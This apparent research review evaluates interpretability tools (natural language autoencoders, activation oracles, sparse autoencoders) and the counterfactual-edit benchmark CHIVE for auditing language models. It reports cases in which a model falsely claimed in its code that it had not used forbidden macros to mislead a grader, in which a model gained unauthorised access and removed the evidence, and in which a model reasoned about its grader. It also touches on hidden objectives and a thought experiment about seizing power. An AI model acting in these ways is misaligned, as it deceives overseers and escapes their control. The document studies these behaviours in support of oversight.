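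The proof rules out a guarantee against private codes, but it doesn't show that real NLAs develop them. The warm start makes a wholesale swap unlikely, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing their NLAs' texts or translating them into French reduced the variance explained only slightly. Other evidence is mixed. Dingeto found private codes in all five standard training runs with small artificial models. Denamganaï tested for them by giving one NLA's texts to another NLA's reconstructor, and found signs of a private code in an NLA for Gemma-3-12B but not in one for Qwen2.5-7B.

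Anthropic's researchers treat the explanations as hypotheses and do not claim that reconstruction proves them. They check them by other means, as they did with the faulty training data and the attribution graph. Šekrst and Geld reply that auditors lack such checks where they need them most. If a model is hiding an objective, there may be no record of the truth to compare with the explanation.

That seems right about records, but an explanation can also be tested by checking its predictions. Šekrst and Geld themselves suggest a procedure based on the rabbit experiment, in which the auditor edits the part of the text that describes what a state does. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support that part, and the auditor should mark it as unverified. If it does, the auditor can steer the model with the difference and see whether it behaves as the edited text implies. The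 rabbit text passed this test about half the time, but most of the claims in published NLA readings haven't been tested.

### What readers can learn from the texts

Denamganaï tested whether NLA texts help a reader separate true statements from similar false ones. Each test had one true description of a conversation and up to eight versions with one or two altered facts. A language model tried to pick out the true one after reading the NLA's text. Because the wording of the options can give the answer away, Denamganaï also recorded the judge's score when it read a text from the wrong conversation, and measured

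gain = (score − score with the wrong text)/(1 − score with the wrong text).

The NLA raised the score from 0.563 to 0.615 for Qwen2.5-7B, a gain of 12%, and the gain for Gemma-3-12B was about 26%. An activation oracle's general description of the same Gemma activations gave a gain of 19%. Reading the conversation itself gave a judge a gain of 92% to 100%. NLA texts were much more useful for identifying which of several unrelated conversations an activation came from, so they conveyed the subject but few of the facts.

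This is a harsh test of the tool. The judge read one text from near the end of each conversation and had to rely on its details, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes across many tokens. The models were also much smaller than Opus 4.6.

A second experiment is closer to what an auditor needs. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion. If a model chose the hinted option only when the hint was present, the hint had caused the answer. For these questions, the activation contained this information, since a simple probe could detect it, but the NLA texts never mentioned the hint. In the tests on Qwen, judges who read the texts gained no more than 8%.

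Bazzani and Mossing found a similar weakness in a third model, Qwen3-8B. Their NLA's ability to show whether a hint had caused a wrong answer stopped improving early in training, and better versions of the NLA scored no higher on this task. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. That would fit Karvonen, Ong and colleagues' finding that NLAs did not help predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Denamganaï's probe is some evidence against this suggestion, though in a different model and with a different kind of hint.

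In the same study, NLAs did better at revealing knowledge that a model has but does not report. When asked to guess a writer's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written, Qwen3-8B was more accurate reading NLA texts about its own activations than reading the document, for almost all of 32 ways of asking. In another test, a broken tool made a task impossible and the model invented the missing information. Some NLA texts for the invented passage contained phrases such as "mock license records", while NLA texts for honest transcripts contained phrases of this kind only about 1% of the time.

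All the scores rose during the first 100 rounds of training. Some, including those for identifying a book's period and for describing how the model had solved a maths problem, later fell while reconstruction continued to improve. Training an NLA until its reconstruction is as good as possible may therefore make it less useful.

NLAs can also compare two versions of a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted a model's activations before fine-tuning from its activations afterward and gave the difference to the original model's NLA. With models trained to hide a secret word, the resulting texts revealed the word in most cases. The most informative positions came before the user's message, so an auditor could find the word without having the model write anything. On models with emergent misalignment,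 the method did better than an approach that did not read activations, but worse than the best existing tools for comparing models.

### Readings in system cards

The compute NLAs require limits how auditors can use them. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors therefore usually choose a suspicious passage first. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the compute needed by averaging activations over many tokens. Averaging made the invented information easier to detect, because signs of it appeared throughout the passage, but it made a secret word harder to find, because the word showed up mainly at one position.

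Anthropic now includes NLA readings in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case from training in which the model had to complete a task without macros, a way of automating steps. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The NLA's texts described the line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work. In another case, Bazzani and Mossing report, an early version of the model gained access it should not have had and then removed the evidence. The texts described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. The researchers could already see the false line and the missing evidence, so the NLA added only a motive, and reconstruction does not verify claims of that kind.

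Bazzani and Mossing describe a different use of NLAs. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used them to find cases in which the model appeared to reason about a grader even though neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading, so someone reading only the transcripts would have missed them. These cases also suggest a testable prediction that the model will behave differently when it has reason to think nobody is grading it.

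METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's wider evidence in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July, but that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

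## Testing interpretability tools on behaviour found in real conversations

The readings in Anthropic's system cards explain behaviour that nobody planted, so there is no known cause to check the explanations against. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues published *Would This Change Your Answer?*, which also studies natural behaviour but adds a way to check its cause. The paper introduces CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated system that looks for odd answers to ordinary chatbot prompts and then edits the prompts to find out what produces them. The researchers used CHIVE to test whether interpretability tools help predict which edits will change the answer.

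### From an odd answer to a tested cause

About 91% of the prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. The rest come from datasets in which a model uses tools or follows a system prompt. CHIVE processes them in four steps.

The target model first answers each prompt 30 times. Claude Opus 4.6 then reads the answers and flags any unexpected behaviour that appears in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question, fixed from then on, for deciding whether an answer shows the behaviour. Next, an agent tests possible causes, typically in 10 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers, and has another model count how many show the behaviour. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep investigations that score at least 8 out of 10. Each investigation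 costs about $2.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, had to explain an animation script. The script contained a function that works like this:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min,

where "random" is at least 0 and less than 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first term is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma said it was between 2 and 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 when the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b" and left the rest of the code alone.

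To turn experiments like this into test questions, the researchers compare the behaviour's rate before the edit, *r*₀, with its rate afterwards, *r*₁. The edit counts as changing the behaviour if

|*r*₁ − *r*₀| ≥ 50 percentage points,

and as having no effect if the difference is at most 15 points. They discard anything in between. The wide gap is sensible, because with 30 answers on each side, chance alone can produce a difference of up to about 25 points. The table applies the rule to the agent's experiments on randomNum.

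| Edit | Answers with the wrong range | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | |
| Rename both parameters "a" and "b" | 3% | Changes the behaviour |
| Rename only "min" | 7% | Changes the behaviour |
| Rename only "max" | 17% | Changes the behaviour |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% | Discarded |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% | Discarded |
| Add a comment explaining the parameters | 73% | No effect |
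| Show the function without the script | 93% | No effect |

The names "max" and "min" together seem to make Gemma expect a range, and this overrides its own arithmetic. Few people would have guessed that a comment explaining the parameters would make so little difference. The agent thought all the edits that had no effect were worth trying, so a predictor can't dismiss them as silly.

The test uses only the measured outcomes as answers. The agent's written explanations are often persuasive, but the researchers expect many of them to be partly wrong. They removed claims with a vague mechanism, an effect that did not reproduce, or an edit that changed several things at once. Removing these claims and balancing the true and false ones reduced the set for Gemma from 4,433 to 1,294.

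### Three tools against a reader of the transcript

The predictor in the main test, Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 points, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In three other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations.

With an activation oracle, Opus chose a stretch of the transcript and asked a question about it. With an NLA, it chose up to 32 tokens per call and received a description of the activation at each one. The sparse autoencoder worked the same way but returned the 15 most active features at each token, with their labels. All three tools had already helped in auditing games with planted behaviours.

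The table gives the results for Gemma, including repeats with two other predictors. Each score is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a random true claim than to a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
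| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools also did not help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B.

The researchers tried several ways to make the tools more useful. When they allowed between 2 and 10 calls, and between 16 and 64 tokens per call, the tools changed Opus's score by between −0.012 and +0.004, and none of the differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. They also revised the predictor's instructions by hand, left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to optimise the instructions and settings for each tool, and gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token in short transcripts, but none of this helped. The result was the same without the filters, and when Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering.

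The comparison could still have missed a small benefit, since another comparison in the paper, with a similar number of claims, has a 95% interval of about ±0.02. But a gain that small would hardly matter to an auditor.

Earlier work on activation oracles had also been discouraging. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried them on several safety-related tasks and struggled to get useful results. *Building better activation oracles* (2026) describes a better training method that made them easier to use but only marginally more capable.

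### What the readings left out

The tools reversed between 8% and 16% of the predictor's answers, and some of these changes were improvements. For example, when a user asked for a small model to build a chatbot with, Gemma recommended MiniLM, which cannot write text. From the transcript alone, Opus gave a 50% chance that Gemma would change its recommendation if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that write text from models that don't, so Opus lowered its estimate to 25%. The edit made no difference to Gemma's recommendation, so the lower estimate was more accurate.

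In another case, the NLA made Opus's prediction worse. A user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a streaming site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had not mentioned. The name appeared once in the prompt, as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers. Opus concluded that Gemma had picked the name because it was well known, and lowered its estimate of the chance that changing the setting would affect the behaviour from 56% to 32%.

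Karvonen and colleagues think the tools failed mainly because their output rarely connects a cause to its effect. The NLA's texts almost always mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour itself. But the edit changed the behaviour in 479 claims, and the texts described one as causing the other in only three of these (0.6%). Checking every token, instead of only those Opus had chosen, raised this to 1.2%.

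Vaguer hints were common but not very informative. The NLA's texts contained at least one such hint for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, so a predictor who gave a claim a 50% chance of being true should raise that only to about 61% on finding a hint. Most of this information was already in the transcript, and adding the hints to a prediction based on the transcript improved its score by just 0.001.

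A reader of the forum version of the study, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, asked whether the tools mostly suggested wrong causes or missed the right ones. The direction of the changes suggests that missing causes were a large part of the problem. When the NLA led Opus to reverse an answer, the change was towards "no effect" more than 80% of the time. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. Opus may have treated a missing clue as evidence that the edit would not matter. This can't be the whole explanation, because the xqc example ended the same way for a different reason.

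A more basic problem may be that a tool's reading describes the model's state on one prompt, whereas a claim about the effect of editing a prompt compares two. The link between cause and behaviour may lie in the model's weights or circuits, where tools that read only activations cannot find it. It may also be present in the activations but not reported by the tools.

A study from October 2026 shows that activations can carry a hidden influence in places where few people would look. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, gave two small models ethical dilemmas, with and without a suggestion from the user that the author of the story was in the wrong. They kept the written response fixed and compared the probabilities that a model gave to each next token under the two prompts. They then trained a small network *F* to edit the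 activations at a middle layer,

*h*′ = *h* + *F*(*h*),

so that the probabilities under one prompt came closer to those under the other. By finding which edits mattered most, they could see where the suggestion exerted its influence. Much of it passed through the question itself and through spaces, line breaks and punctuation. The models often didn't mention the suggestion at all. In one of them, a search of 500 responses found only four that did.

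They also found that, in a small DeepSeek model, training *F* to reproduce the other prompt's activations closed 20% of the gap between the two sets of probabilities, while training it to reproduce the probabilities closed 48%. NLAs and sparse autoencoders learn by reproducing activations, so they may leave out details that matter to the model's output. Training *F* requires the results of both prompts, so this method can help explain a measured effect but can't forecast one.

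### Suggesting causes

Some researchers defend these tools as a source of hypotheses that people can test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that auditors are short of hypotheses. For each of the four main puzzles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used to show what NLAs can do, they described the behaviour but not its cause. They then asked two older models, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, for their five best guesses at the cause, ten times each.

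For the English prompts that drew Russian replies, Opus 4.1 named the faulty training data among its first three guesses every time, and Opus 4.5 did so six times out of ten. For the rigged arithmetic tool, the first guess was always right. Neither model could have learned the answers from the NLA paper, because it came out after their training data ended.

The comparison may make the guessers look better than they are, because the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers and could have unintentionally emphasised the relevant details. A tool that looks through thousands of transcripts for strange readings could also find problems that nobody has noticed. But once someone has noticed a strange behaviour, a capable model can usually list some plausible causes. It is harder to work out which one is right, and the tools did not help with that task, which is the one CHIVE tests.

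### Training models to predict themselves

CHIVE's experiments can also be used as training data. The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3.5-397B, on roughly 40,000 claims each. Each model was given one of its own transcripts and had to predict, yes or no, whether a particular edit would change its behaviour. Opus ran the experiments on the smaller model, while the larger model ran them on itself, so its training did not depend on help from a more capable model.

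Both models became much better at predicting the effects of new edits, including edits to conversations from the automated tester Petri. Their scores were within 0.03 of the score Opus 4.8 got when it read the same transcripts.

They also improved on a task that was not part of the training. Each question came with a hint, either the user's opinion about a moral dispute or a suggested answer to an exam question, and the model was asked whether it would have answered differently without the hint. The table shows how often it answered yes, first for cases where the hint had changed its answer and then for cases where it had not.

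| Model and hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% / 100% | 82% / 9% | 67% / 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, suggested answer | 99% / 99% | 83% / 53% | 75% / 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 32% / 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, suggested answer | 19% / 1% | 45% / 1% | 62% / 3% |

Before training, the small model answered yes to almost everything. After training, it was better than Opus at detecting when a user's opinion had influenced it, but it still raised many false alarms about exam questions. The large model still rarely reported any influence, though it ranked the cases better than before.

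Training the models to write out the causes of their behaviour was less successful. Their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident and specific but often wrong.

The improvement on yes-or-no questions could have two sources. The training examples may teach a model how it tends to behave, which another model could learn from them too. The model may also have privileged access, which is information about its own internal state that other models lack. To separate the two, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen, then trained both on the same claims about Llama. In each case, the other model predicted the target's behaviour as well as the target itself did. Earlier research found that the same two models had an advantage in predicting their own behaviour on the narrower task of judging hints. Nobody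 is sure why the results differ, but models may need more training before an advantage appears on such varied questions.

A separate study from November, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), reports some evidence that privileged access helps. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own conversations in a separate "observer" role. The tests covered behaviour such as flattery, lying and cheating on programming tasks. The observer averaged 0.907 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, compared with 0.828 for GLM-5.3, a different model that read the transcripts. Two other models given the same training scored 0.684 and 0.647. The researchers conclude that privileged access probably contributed, but they don't know whether the observer can report internal states that leave no trace in the model's outputs.

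But the two other models did worse than GLM-5.3, which had no special training. One test was to judge whether the model had lied, for example by claiming to be human or to have run code. GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 from the transcript alone, while the two trained models never scored above 0.63. GLM-5.3 had no access to the model's internals either, so lack of access can't explain their failure on this test. The training probably suited them badly, so their low averages are weak evidence of privileged access. CHIVE played only a limited part in this study, supplying some of the data for a later stage of training. That stage taught the observer to reason before answering and raised its score in that mode from 0.719 to 0.823, about the same as GLM-5.3's.

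### The case for ignoring the internals

These results fit an older objection to interpretability research. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. In his view, researchers had mostly used it to explain phenomena they had already discovered by other means, and it had rarely helped them predict anything.

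One argument in the post is that a network's behaviour also depends on things outside it. If a machine looks up a recipe and follows it, you need to read the recipe book to know what it will cook, however well you understand the machine. A chatbot's prompt is a bit like that book. On this view, someone who knows the prompt and the world it describes may predict a model's behaviour better than someone who studies its activations.

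The post also quotes Evan Hubinger on why a dangerous plan might not be visible inside a model. A factory cleaning robot has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. Likewise, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no thoughts about doing so, but still do it if it gets the chance. Even a tool that read the model's current activations perfectly would then find no plan to seize power.

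In CHIVE, a predictor that read only the prompt and the answer did as well as one that could also read the activations. Training on examples of the model's behaviour did improve predictions, and it helped an outsider as much as the model itself. This supports the objection, at least for today's tools, but it is weaker evidence about what interpretability could eventually do. Richard Ngo made this point in a reply to the post, comparing the demand for practical uses to asking Galileo to justify astronomy. Charbel-Raphaël answered that this argument would excuse any line of research. He later became more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and methods for steering models.

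### Distance from a real audit

Karvonen and colleagues note that their test differs in several ways from how auditors use these tools. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. More sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, might have a clearer internal representation. Simple behaviours can also involve little thought. Asked to pick two shows from a list and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers when it was listed first, but in only 4 when it was listed last. The model wrote in its reasoning that the show was popular. If it had just learned that lists often start with the best item, there may have been little for a tool to find. Still, the researchers admit that failing on simple behaviours is not encouraging for harder ones.

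The predictors could read activations but not change them. This rule was necessary because steering the model could have come close to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to forecast. But the rule also excluded the kind of evidence that made several of the earlier cases convincing, which an auditor could use. The result therefore applies to reading activations, not to interpretability as a whole.

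Nobody knows the best possible score either, since some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the edit. Opus's predictions do seem to leave some room for improvement, because the trained model scored 0.033 higher than Opus on the unfiltered claims about Qwen3.5-397B (95% interval 0.021 to 0.044).

Better-trained tools might capture some of what is missing. In another test in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, each method saw only a user's message and answered multiple-choice questions about the model's reply. An activation oracle trained partly on predicting behaviour was right 71% of the time, compared with 63% for the observer and 48% for GLM-5.3. This is a success for a tool that reads activations, but the oracle was an adapted copy of the target model, so it may have done well partly by working out what it would have written itself.

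The biggest difference is that anyone who can run a model can find out what a CHIVE edit does by trying it, whereas auditors most need interpretability when they can't do that. Samuel Marks, a co-author of the study, argues in a comment on the forum version that CHIVE was a fair test and that the result lowered his opinion of the tools, but that it did not test the best case for them. One of his examples is a model that avoids causing serious harm because it internally classifies the situation as a possible test without saying so. This is hard to check by experiment because developers can't easily stage a realistic opportunity for such harm. Another is answers with flaws that the model detects but that are too subtle for people to notice.

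System cards often make claims about what a model believed, such as that it saw bypassing its permissions as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues note that this claim is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it seen the bypass as wrong. That is a prediction about behaviour in a changed situation, and the tools failed to improve similar predictions in CHIVE. They therefore recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive, and testing them by intervening on the model or its prompt where possible. They also suggest that system cards distinguish what could be learned only with the tool from what a reader could learn from the transcript. Most published cases don't make this distinction.

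The test may also make transcripts look more useful than they will be in future audits. Opus 4.8 is far more capable than Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B, so it can often recognise their mistakes and guess what caused them. A developer auditing its most capable model has no stronger model to read the transcripts. Reading activations might then add more, but the tools would also have to work on a model whose reasoning is harder to follow.
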